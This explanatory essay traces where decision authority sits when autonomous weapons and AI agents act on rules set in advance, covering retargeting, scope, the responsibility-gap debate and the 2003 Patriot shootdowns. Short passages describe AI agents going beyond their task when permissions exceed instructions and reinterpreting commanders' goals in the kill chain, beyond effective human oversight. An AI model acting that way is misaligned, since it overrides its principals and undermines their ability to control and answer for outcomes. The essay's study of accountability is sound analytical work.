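# Where decision authority sits when automated weapons and AI agents act on rules set in advance

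## How a decision is handed to a machine before it acts

Delegated authority is the power to make a choice on someone else's behalf, within limits that person sets. Armed forces have delegated choices to machines for decades. German submarines in the Second World War carried an acoustic torpedo, the Zaunkönig ("Wren"), which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that the crew had already found the ship and aimed at it, so the microphones did little more than correct the aim. When a weapon can search for hours, its users decide in advance only what counts as a target and where the weapon may look. Which ship or radar it strikes depends on what it finds.

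The US Department of Defense counts as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a UN expert group largely followed that wording in its 2026 definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this includes weapons as old as the landmine, as well as missiles that home in on radar signals. Scharre and Horowitz apply a narrower test, whether a human has decided on the specific targets, and by that test a missile fired at a known radar is not an autonomous weapon. Loose use of such labels can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Since the label settles so little, it is more useful to examine each point at which people shape what a weapon will do and ask which decisions they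 leave for later.

### From policy to abort

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces a list of phases that the UN group drew up in 2018. The list runs from the first study of a weapon to the review after its use, and the seven stages below follow it fairly closely.

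Ministers and senior officials first set policy on what kinds of weapon their forces may build and whose approval each kind needs, with no particular target in mind. The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that Kathleen Hicks approved as deputy secretary of defense. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also wants the official definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, because the choice of what to strike may happen there, well before any drone takes off.

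At the design stage, engineers decide what the weapon can sense and which pattern of readings will make it fire. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, centred a 2019 paper on this pattern, which it called a "target profile". An anti-vehicle mine has a very simple profile, a pressure of more than about 150 kg, which a tractor fits as well as a tank does. Designers can narrow a profile to exclude more bystanders, but a very narrow one also misses real targets.

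Test engineers and lawyers then decide whether the weapon may enter service. They need to be able to understand and predict its behaviour, though Boulanin and colleagues concede that no engineer can foresee what a system will do in every situation. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that can alter its own program as it learns in the field almost certainly cannot go through the testing that lawful use requires.

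Much closer to the attack, mission planners load the settings. They define the objective, choose the target profiles and enter the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when troops may use force. For some weapons, the term also covers the constraints that the planner loads. Planners may be able to add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals. These settings all depend on an assessment of the area that somebody made hours or days earlier, so Boulanin and colleagues insist that careful work at the early stages cannot replace judgement about the specific attack.

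Activation is the moment when a person launches the weapon, after which it can act without further approval. Typically a commander gives the order and an operator carries it out. How much they know at that moment varies widely. A fighter pilot may fire a missile that holds no data on any particular aircraft and starts searching for a target only when it reaches a certain point in the sky. The pilot still chooses the target by timing and aiming the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the missile's view. But someone who launches a weapon to search a wide area does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

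A person may still supervise after that. Specialists call the human "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval before each attack, "on the loop" if it attacks unless somebody steps in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in. A veto is a supervisor's power to stop an action before it takes effect, so its usefulness depends on how much time the supervisor has. By 2015 at least 30 countries used or were developing defensive systems with a human on the loop, such as the American Patriot and Aegis, which shoot down missiles and aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz accept that the operators may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, though they can still prevent the next one. Even when a person must approve each shot, if they merely rubber-stamp what the machine proposes, Boulanin and colleagues would treat the system as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. They also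 cite a staffing rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which asks for one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer, so a drone with one payload would need three people.

The last stage is abort. Some guided missiles have a radio link through which the crew can call off the attack. "Fire and forget" weapons have none, and a cruise missile may be in the air for several hours. Designers can also build in an automatic abort, such as making the weapon destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area. An automatic abort matters most when an enemy jams the link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that from then on, only what people entered before launch still applies.

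### Preset targets and three ways of changing them

A preset target is a particular object or place that a person chose before launch. For example, a planner enters the coordinates of a bridge, and a satellite-guided bomb flies to them. A target profile describes a kind of thing, and the weapon attacks whatever matches it. Some weapons can also change targets after launch, in three ways.

In ordered retargeting, a person sends the weapon a new target during the mission. The American Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link for this. If the crew learns that the targeted depot is empty, it can redirect the missile to another.

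A weapon with rule-based retargeting needs no message to pick a new target, because it follows rules that somebody loaded beforehand. For example, an anti-ship missile might have the rule "attack the largest warship in the group; if it is already sinking, attack the next largest". Nobody chose the second ship by name, but a planner who knew the enemy's formation could have worked out which ship it would be.

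Goal-based retargeting goes further, because the system itself works out what to act on next from a stated goal. For example, a system might be given the goal of stopping supplies from reaching an island. After a freighter sinks, it calculates that destroying the harbour's only crane would delay supplies longest, and it attacks the crane. No one had listed cranes as targets, and the human planner might have refused to approve the attack if asked.

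Article 36 proposes a legal ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force. The ban would seem to cover the crane case, if the system in effect creates a new target profile for itself, but not the missile with the fixed rule. In practice the distinction may be hard to maintain, because a long enough list of rules can also produce results that its author did not foresee.

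### Scope, and how much it leaves open

The limits of a delegation are its scope. For a weapon there are four:

- the types of target it may attack
- the area in which it may attack them
- how long it may go on
- how many times it may engage

The limits set on a weapon in advance depend on one another. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weapon which operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area, because people surrender, civilians arrive and the planner's information goes out of date. The hardware sometimes limits the number of strikes. A missile with one warhead can hit the wrong target only once, whereas a defensive battery with a full magazine can repeat the same error until somebody switches it off.

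A small calculation, purely as an illustration, shows what the area alone can do. Suppose that a stretch of sea holds one uninvolved vessel per 100 square km, a density of 0.01 per square km. The expected number of such vessels in a seeker's view is the density times the area it looks at. One missile looks only at 1 square km around a point that a person chose:

0.01 × 1 = 0.01 vessels

Another searches a lane 10 km wide and 60 km long:

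0.01 × (10 × 60) = 6 vessels

If vessels are scattered randomly and independently, the chance of finding at least one in view is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number in view. This is about 1 per cent for the first missile and 99.8 per cent for the second. A good target profile helps, but even if only one vessel in ten resembles the target, the second missile has a 45 per cent chance of meeting at least one lookalike (N = 0.6). The person who launches does the same thing in both cases, but the first launch nearly settles what the missile will hit, while the second leaves much of that to the seeker and that day's traffic.

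Scharre and Horowitz describe two real weapons with much the same contrast, both of which attack radars. The American HARM has a range of 90 km and a speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and a crew that fired it without a known radar to aim at would very likely waste it. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours, and its users launch it to search for radars. The seeker on a weapon like the Harpy need not be more sophisticated than the one on a homing missile.

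Because the HARM's flight is short, a person has to choose the target. If engineers gave a similar missile more fuel, that need would ease, and crews might begin to launch it in the hope of finding a target, without anyone having decided that they could. Scope creep occurs when a machine comes to decide more in practice without anyone making a new decision to allow it.

### Control and responsibility

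Control means being able to affect the outcome, and responsibility means being answerable for it. They often go together, but someone can have much of one and little of the other. The engineer who chose the pressure at which a mine goes off greatly influences whom it kills, but may never have to answer for it. A commander may have to answer for a missile that no one can call back. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that American policy places duties on people near the end of the chain. Those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. People disagree about whether care at launch is enough to make the later choice theirs.

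In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, and they had no link to it while it flew. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

Five questions help to sort out a case like this one:

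1. What did people fix beforehand? Here it was the kind of target and the site.
2. What did they leave open? The drone's software had to find a tank and steer a path to it.
3. Who could stop it? Apparently nobody could, once it was in the air.
4. Had conditions changed since somebody approved the settings? There were civilians close to where the drone exploded, but it is unclear whether they were there when the operators programmed it, or whether the operators knew.
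5. Whom did anyone hold responsible? Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that prosecutors could reach a commander in such a case, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

The second answer slightly weakens the example, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz offers as a case of a machine choosing whom to kill. If the drone hit a building on its way to the tanks, the fault lay more in its steering than in its choice of target.

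The same stages and questions apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out steps with tools such as code, files and the internet. Its developer writes the usage policies and designs and tests the model, and the customer loads the settings, which include permissions and instructions. A permission is something the agent is technically able to do, such as deleting files, while an instruction is what somebody told it to do or not to do. Activation happens when a user starts the task, and the user may then watch, veto single steps or end the run. Users commonly give an agent a goal and let it find the steps, so its choice of the next file or website is similar to goal-based retargeting. If its permissions are broader than its instructions, it can go beyond its task without being technically blocked.

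## Arguments about who makes the decision

When a weapon hits something that nobody picked out individually, it is not obvious that anyone decided to hit it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this for some twenty years, and much of the argument is now about "meaningful human control". According to the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, when he wanted the British government to guarantee such control over individual attacks. The phrase became popular without anyone settling what people must control, or how. UN negotiators have since moved to other wording, but the dispute continues. Part of the dispute arises because some writers ask who had control and others ask who is responsible.

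### The software as an earlier decision

The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, that people make the decision in every case, only earlier than usual when a weapon is autonomous. People write the weapon's software, and they define the process whether their instructions lay down fixed steps or describe how the weapon should learn from what it senses. An armed force that uses an autonomous weapon is therefore choosing between a decision that somebody makes during the attack and one that somebody specified beforehand for a computer to carry out. In his view, the operators still exercise control, and the control system is their means of doing so.

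Automating a weapon changes the kind of decision that people make. An operator may still pick each target, or may decide only broader, "policy-like" matters and rely on the software to apply those decisions. McFarland concludes that commanders may rely on such a weapon only as far as somebody can show that it works within all the legal and ethical limits, and that some attacks will still need a person closely involved. In an earlier article, McFarland argues that control and responsibility move towards the people who develop and deploy the weapon, since they make more of the decisions that an operator used to make on the spot.

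McFarland also argues that control and dignity should be treated as separate issues. Some critics think it is degrading for a machine to kill a person, no matter how well people control the machine. If they are right, states could require human involvement for its own sake, without presenting it as a matter of control.

It is harder to attribute a weapon's decisions to its programmers if the weapon can learn. One reader commented under the post that programmers have control until the machine learns something, and cannot anticipate what comes after. A reply said that developers would have to limit in advance what a weapon can learn, and test the learning part like any other program. The exchange left open whether developers would have to foresee every change or only keep the weapon's behaviour within bounds, and whether each new behaviour would need its own legal review.

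A more basic objection applies even to weapons that do not learn. Someone can define a process without deciding its outcome. A person who designs a lottery, for example, decides how the winner is drawn but not who wins. Another commenter made roughly this point, and doubted that a programmer's choice of software design amounts to a judgement that a particular object is a military target. McFarland answers that a person activated the weapon knowing that it might attack. That seems right, but it attributes the decision mostly to whoever launches the weapon rather than to the programmer.

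### The commander's last chance to decide

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, emphasises the decisions people make during the targeting process. NATO staff work through six phases for a planned attack. They turn political goals into military tasks, develop and approve a list of targets, analyse which weapons would suit each target, assign the weapons, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. The approved targets may be specific, such as a certain vehicle at a certain location, or a type, such as enemy vehicles of a certain model.

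The fifth phase includes a moment after which people can no longer influence the resulting violence. Roorda calls it the point of no return. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform assigned to find and attack tanks in a certain area, it comes when the platform sets off, possibly long before it fires. Whoever lets the process go past that point has made the central decision and bears responsibility for it.

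That person needs to know at least five things:

- the situation at the time
- how the weapon is likely to behave
- how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the orders require

Someone who is not satisfied on these points can narrow the weapon's scope, gather more intelligence or call the attack off. The law of war requires attacks to comply with its rules, and in Roorda's reading either the weapon's abilities or the way people use it can ensure that they do. The weapon itself therefore does not have to be able to tell a soldier from a civilian. One odd result, Roorda points out, is that a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a crude one, because the sophisticated weapon's reactions are harder to understand.

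The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* likewise says the commander ultimately decides whether to use such a weapon in an operation. It adds that the law already requires combatants to find out about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, so a new "control" requirement would contribute little on that point.

The most awkward case for this view involves a piloted F-16 rather than an autonomous weapon. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), the legal researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a pilot whose task is to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommendation on which bombs to use. The bombs steer by satellite, and a computer suggests when to release them. The pilot flies to the right area and presses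 a switch, typically without seeing the compound, and does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any stage.

This pilot is the last person who can prevent the strike, but knows most of Roorda's five things only by trusting other people. Roorda could reply that the trust is reasonable because planners have already vetted the target, but then the planners' decisions matter at least as much as the pilot's.

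Wood focuses less on the moment of launch than on the limits people set before it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people need to be in the policy loop but don't need to be in the firing loop, or even able to watch it.

Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. They can require several kinds of sensor to agree before it fires, or load a list of markings it must never attack. Each limit removes some unwanted outcomes. With enough limits, the weapon does little besides what its users intend. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending". If it hits a bulldozer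 anyway, the users knowingly took that risk, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are shooting from.

Wood's argument applies only if users understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. It also assumes that they act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have a stricter test. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and they doubt that autonomous weapons can do so. Wood replies with the example of an office thermostat. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous visits, and the owner of the office forgets to turn up the heating. Wood argues that although the thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's needs, the owner still controls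 it and is to blame for forgetting.

The reply works well for weaknesses that users know about, but less well for errors that nobody had reason to expect. For example, a sensor might mistake one model of bus for a tank when the road is wet. The weapon's users may have set every limit carefully without knowing that they were putting a bus at risk.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can influence it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets that condition. But a machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so its makers gradually lose the ability to predict it, and its operators may never have had that ability. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does.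 He thought it unrealistic for society to give up these machines, so it would have to face the gap in responsibility.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow considers who could be blamed. The designers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that makes its own choices will sooner or later do things they did not intend. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the victims. Armies could assign responsibility to the commander anyway, as they do when artillery misses, but Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more the machine's own choices explain the result. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Because Sparrow holds that somebody must be answerable for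 deaths in a just war, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Wood argues that the machine does not choose anything. Software turns inputs into outputs, sometimes with an element of chance, but older weapons involve chance too. Nobody can say where each fragment of a grenade will land, yet the soldier who throws it controls the grenade. Somebody who fires blindly into the air does not control where the bullets come down, but Wood would say that this person still has control of the weapon and is using it with criminal negligence.

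Roorda argues instead that people may escape punishment for wrongs in war whatever weapon they used, so anyone worried about this should look to criminal law, states' acceptance of international courts and openness about what happened.

Neither reply fully resolves the problem. Armies know how grenade fragments spread because they have tested grenades, so a commander can weigh the risk. Armies may have no comparable knowledge of a recognition fault that never appeared in testing. The fact that some people already escape blame is a weak reason to accept more such cases.

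Still, the responsibility gap is probably smaller for weapons that follow fixed rules. Matthias was writing about machines that change their own rules, and Sparrow about a machine that acts for something like its own reasons. If a weapon does neither, investigators can ask whether its users were careless, even if they didn't choose the victim. NATO's doctrine, which Roorda quotes, does not accept recklessness, negligence or wilful blindness as an excuse. The remaining hard cases are those in which everyone took reasonable care.

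### A decision spread over many people

Matthias and Sparrow look for one person who had enough control, whereas the doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) looks for several people who each had some. Hughes places the weapon at the centre of four layers of control, which roughly group the stages from policy to attack. Political leaders decide whether to fight with such weapons, procurement officials review and approve them, developers make the technical choices, and users make the tactical choices.

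If the people in every layer apply the law correctly, the weapon is left with only the freedom the law permits. If something goes wrong, Hughes treats the weapon as these people's legal agent, so they count as having acted through it.

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes targeting as a process to which many people contribute. It draws on field research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners. Before a target gets onto NATO's list, analysts work out how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, which can take many months. Others check that the intelligence is correct and that an attack would serve the commander's goals and comply with the law. The target then goes before a board on which legal and political advisers sit with the commander. Much of this happens before anyone has chosen a weapon. One intelligence specialist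 at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the targeting work.

For this reason, Ekelhof thinks that whether the F-16 pilot had meaningful control may be the wrong question, and would rather ask whether the armed force as an organisation had it. This differs considerably from Roorda's focus on a single central decision, although both writers start from the same NATO process. A text from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes a similarly broad view, treating human control as all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

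Software can therefore also shape the choice of target without being part of any weapon. A program that sorts drone footage determines what an analyst sees, and the labels it attaches, such as "combatant" or "hostile intent", may influence who is put on the target list. Ekelhof compares looking only at the weapon to doing a jigsaw puzzle while staring at one corner through a drinking straw.

One worry is that when so many people share a decision, nobody may answer for it. Ekelhof accepts that this could happen. Each link in the chain limits what the next can do, and accountability may suffer if armed forces add new software without thinking through its effects. Hughes is more confident, arguing that existing law is enough in most cases because people in each layer have their own duties, but suggests a modest new rule on the responsibility of those who review weapons.

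Blame may fall on a few people even when control is spread widely. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish examined two accidents in highly automated systems: the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases the people at the controls took much of the blame, although the machinery had given them confusing information. At Three Mile Island, for instance, a light showed only that the control system had signalled a valve to close, when the valve had actually stuck open. Elish compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator instead protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

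Two famous civilian accidents cannot show how often this happens, but they give a reason to be suspicious when an armed force cites an operator's presence as proof that a person was in control.

### Agents that interpret a goal

McFarland, Roorda, Wood and Hughes all assume that what people intended beforehand still explains what the machine does later. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this assumption fails for some AI agents. (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

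The agents Davidovic has in mind would mostly do data fusion, which means combining drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and human reports into one picture of the battlefield. A commander might tell an agent in plain words that one of several trucks probably holds a hostage, and ask it to find out which. The agent could plan a search, send another sensor for a closer look and detect that three cameras had caught a patch of blue similar to the hostage's clothing. Older software could raise only the kinds of alert its programmers had anticipated.

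Davidovic admits that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with this. The main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, but there is no public evidence that it runs on such agents. In its January 2026 AI strategy, however, the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic picks out four features that make these agents useful, and argues that each moves some authority from people to the machine:

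- **Initiative:** the agent settles when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. Even if programmers write an explicit rule about when to ask, the language model interprets the rule.
- **Interpretation:** the agent reasons over messy and conflicting reports, in ways that are hard for anyone to inspect.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** the agent breaks the commander's goal into sub-goals and reorders them as circumstances change, and in doing so it restates what the commander wanted.
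- **Dynamic memory:** earlier events affect how the agent handles later ones. It may treat two situations differently that look the same to an observer, who then cannot tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

Davidovic's fairly modest standard is that human judgement must be part of an ordinary explanation of why one target was hit and not another. If an AI agent selected and weighed the evidence, most of that explanation concerns the agent, and neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain the result.

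A critic might answer that people exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the agent, and that most policy proposals already count judgement exercised before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but argues that judgement too far removed from the outcome no longer serves the purposes people wanted it for, such as safety or the ability to assign responsibility. Once the agent has divided up the goal and revised its plan based on what it remembers, the intentions of the testers and the commander do not explain why it singled out this truck. Davidovic does not settle how far is too far, but calls it one of the most important questions in the debate.

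On this account, having a person approve the strike at the end would not help much either. Davidovic imagines a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out a video that confirms the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the charge. Live supervision has a different problem, because people could not keep up with the amount of processing and would need another AI system to monitor it.

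Wood defends the use of autonomous weapons but is wary of software that recommends targets. Wood argues that people who defer to its recommendations "offload" their will onto it. Although they approve every strike, they may have less control than someone who launches a weapon within tight limits and has no further contact with it.

Davidovic probably goes too far in suggesting that human intent could not sufficiently explain any outcome. If a commander asks for a hostage search, that request explains why the agent was examining trucks. The argument is more convincing when applied to the most important detail, why the agent settled on a particular truck. The argument is also conceptual, and Davidovic reports no tests of how often agents depart from what a commander meant. If they rarely did, the commander's intent would explain a good deal.

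### Command instead of control

Commanders have long relied on subordinates to interpret their goals, so interpretation alone may not break the link between a commander's decision and the resulting action. Under "mission command", which dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command.

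Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that armed forces aim for meaningful human command of machines instead of meaningful human control. In the Australian doctrine they use, command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do. They think that people who talk of control assume fairly simple machines and a person who micromanages them, and that this assumption limits what more autonomous machines could do.

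However, mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet its principles, and for several they answer "Yes and No". A lieutenant who misreads an order can explain afterwards what it seemed to mean, and may face a court martial. An agent can also generate an explanation, but Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be meaningfully punished. If only the human can be accountable, a commander would have to answer for the machine's interpretations as well as for the order, and commanders may well be reluctant to accept that for a system they cannot predict.

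### One patrol weapon on two missions

An invented case can help test these arguments. A small armed drone patrols inland from a coast. At noon an analyst spots an enemy missile launcher in a new photograph. At two o'clock a commander orders the attack and an operator launches the drone, which has no radio link. It arrives at three, after the launcher has driven away.

Suppose first that the drone has a preset target, the coordinates of the launcher's parking place. It strikes them and kills two people in a water truck that has since pulled in. The various writers would expect an inquiry to reach fairly similar findings. McFarland would say that a person made the decision by choosing the coordinates. Roorda and Wood would look at two o'clock, and ask whether the commander had allowed for the launcher moving. As an illustration, if launchers of this type stay in one place for three hours on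 average and leave at random, the chance that one is still there three hours after the photograph is:

e^(−3/3) ≈ 0.37

If the commander knew this figure, they knowingly attacked a place that the launcher had probably left. Matthias and Sparrow would see no responsibility gap, because the drone did not select the target. Hughes would expect failures in other layers too, perhaps in approving the drone for use against moving targets. Elish would expect the operator to get more blame than someone with so little influence deserves. Davidovic would not object to the drone, but might object to the photograph if an AI agent had picked it out of thousands.

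Suppose the planner has also loaded a retargeting rule. If the launcher is gone, the drone is to search within 5 km for 20 minutes and attack the vehicle that best matches a launcher, if its match score is at least 80 out of 100. The drone finds a well-drilling truck with its mast folded along its back, scores it at 84 and destroys it, killing two workers.

On the figures above, the launcher will have left on about 63 of every 100 such missions, so the drone will search for its own target more often than not. Nobody decided that it should do so this often, and the planner may have thought of the rule as a fallback. The commander may also feel freer to launch on old information, because the mission no longer fails if the launcher has moved.

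On this version of the mission, the arguments lead to different predictions:

| Argument | What an inquiry would find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision came earlier (McFarland) | The drone did what its rule and target profile specified, and investigators can name the people who wrote and loaded them. | Even with full records, nobody can work out why the drone picked the drilling truck. |
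| The commander decided (Roorda, Wood) | The decision to launch explains the deaths, and investigators can judge it by what the commander knew about the drone and the area. | Nobody could reasonably have known before launch that the drone might confuse the two vehicles. |
| Nobody fully decided (Matthias, Sparrow) | Everyone did their job properly, and no one deserves the blame. | Somebody ignored a warning or skipped a test. |
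| Many people decided (Hughes, Ekelhof, Elish) | Several people contributed, for example reviewers who never tried the drone on drilling trucks, but the operator takes most of the blame. | One person's choice explains almost everything, or the blame matches each person's influence. |
| Goal-based systems break the link (Davidovic) | The link holds, because people wrote the rule. It would break if an agent had drawn up the search from a general goal. | With such an agent in charge, investigators can still explain the choice of truck by what a person intended. |

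Several of these findings could be true together. Investigators might trace the strike to the threshold of 80 and also conclude that the planner had no reason to think 80 was too low. McFarland would then be right about who made the decision, and Sparrow would be right that nobody deserves the blame. Roorda and Wood would probably ask whether a commander may launch the drone without evidence of how well it tells launchers from other long trucks. If not, the commander was at fault. If commanders may assume that weapons reviewers have checked this, investigators would have to ask the reviewers what they tested.

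## Inquiries into weapons whose rules or targets were set in advance

The best-documented real counterparts to the invented drilling-truck strike come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army had deployed batteries of the ground-based Patriot system, mainly to protect troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Within eleven days, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen, and the pilot of another friendly jet fired on a battery. In both shootdowns, the system had classified a jet as a missile, using criteria that people had programmed in beforehand.

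### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found about the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, as the second of a pair. The board reconstructed these steps:

1. The pilot kept to the published speed and height for returning aircraft and, at just under 18,000 feet, began to descend towards the base. A Patriot battery that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles tracked the jet.
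2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, under a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer.
3. The flight path and the missing answer both fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly towards them.
4. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.
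5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

Coalition aircraft could answer the query with an encrypted code, called Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which may not have triggered any warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with broken IFF.

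The label on the screen mattered so much because the battery's orders allowed it to fire at certain missiles but not at jets. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, the Patriots in Iraq had no air-defence role. They were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Once the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire without breaking any order.

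The RAF board called the classification criteria "very broad". Whoever programmed them had drawn on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a profile wide enough to cover them all also covered a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought the profile should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Its width made mistakes like this one more likely over Kuwait, where many friendly aircraft were flying. A wide profile does make some sense for a system that an army may send anywhere, since it is less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile.

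### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. SpaceNews reported that the battery had locked on to the jet. The pilot believed the radar had targeted the plane, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (2004, surviving in a reworked copy). At the time, a military spokesman told the Associated Press (2003) it was unclear whether an IFF failure was responsible. The Defense Science Board's public summary describes the incident in one sentence, as an aircraft firing on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

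The second shootdown happened on 2 April near Karbala, in central Iraq, as two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, where staff also labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered a launch, and two missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

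The second report should have reassured people only if the two batteries were unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each battery mistakes one friendly jet in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same friendly jet one time in a million. If both run the same software and it misclassifies the same flight paths, both will be wrong nearly one time in 1,000, so the second report adds almost no evidence.

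Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, suggested a possible reason in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Batteries placed close together may have picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets, which the system matched to real aircraft. If this hypothesis is right, the batteries' errors were not independent.

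### Whether the crew or the machine fired

Some accounts suggest that the Patriots fired by themselves. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a slide presentation for an MIT course, Bertuccelli (2004) distinguishes a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew has to respond before the system engages, from an automatic mode, in which it engages without them. Beside the automatic mode, Bertuccelli notes that the shootdowns were "believed to be in this mode".

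Bertuccelli's slides are dated 13 May 2004, one day before the US military reported its conclusions on the Tornado. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators found that the missile crew fired and acted within the rules. The RAF board also found that the crew launched the missile.

The evidence on the F/A-18 is slightly less complete. According to the Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch. In the passage that NBC News quotes, Central Command wrote that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that the proper procedures for obtaining that status were breached, and that two missiles "were launched". People clearly decided to engage, but this wording does not show how the last step happened at the battery. In the F-16 incident, only the pilot fired.

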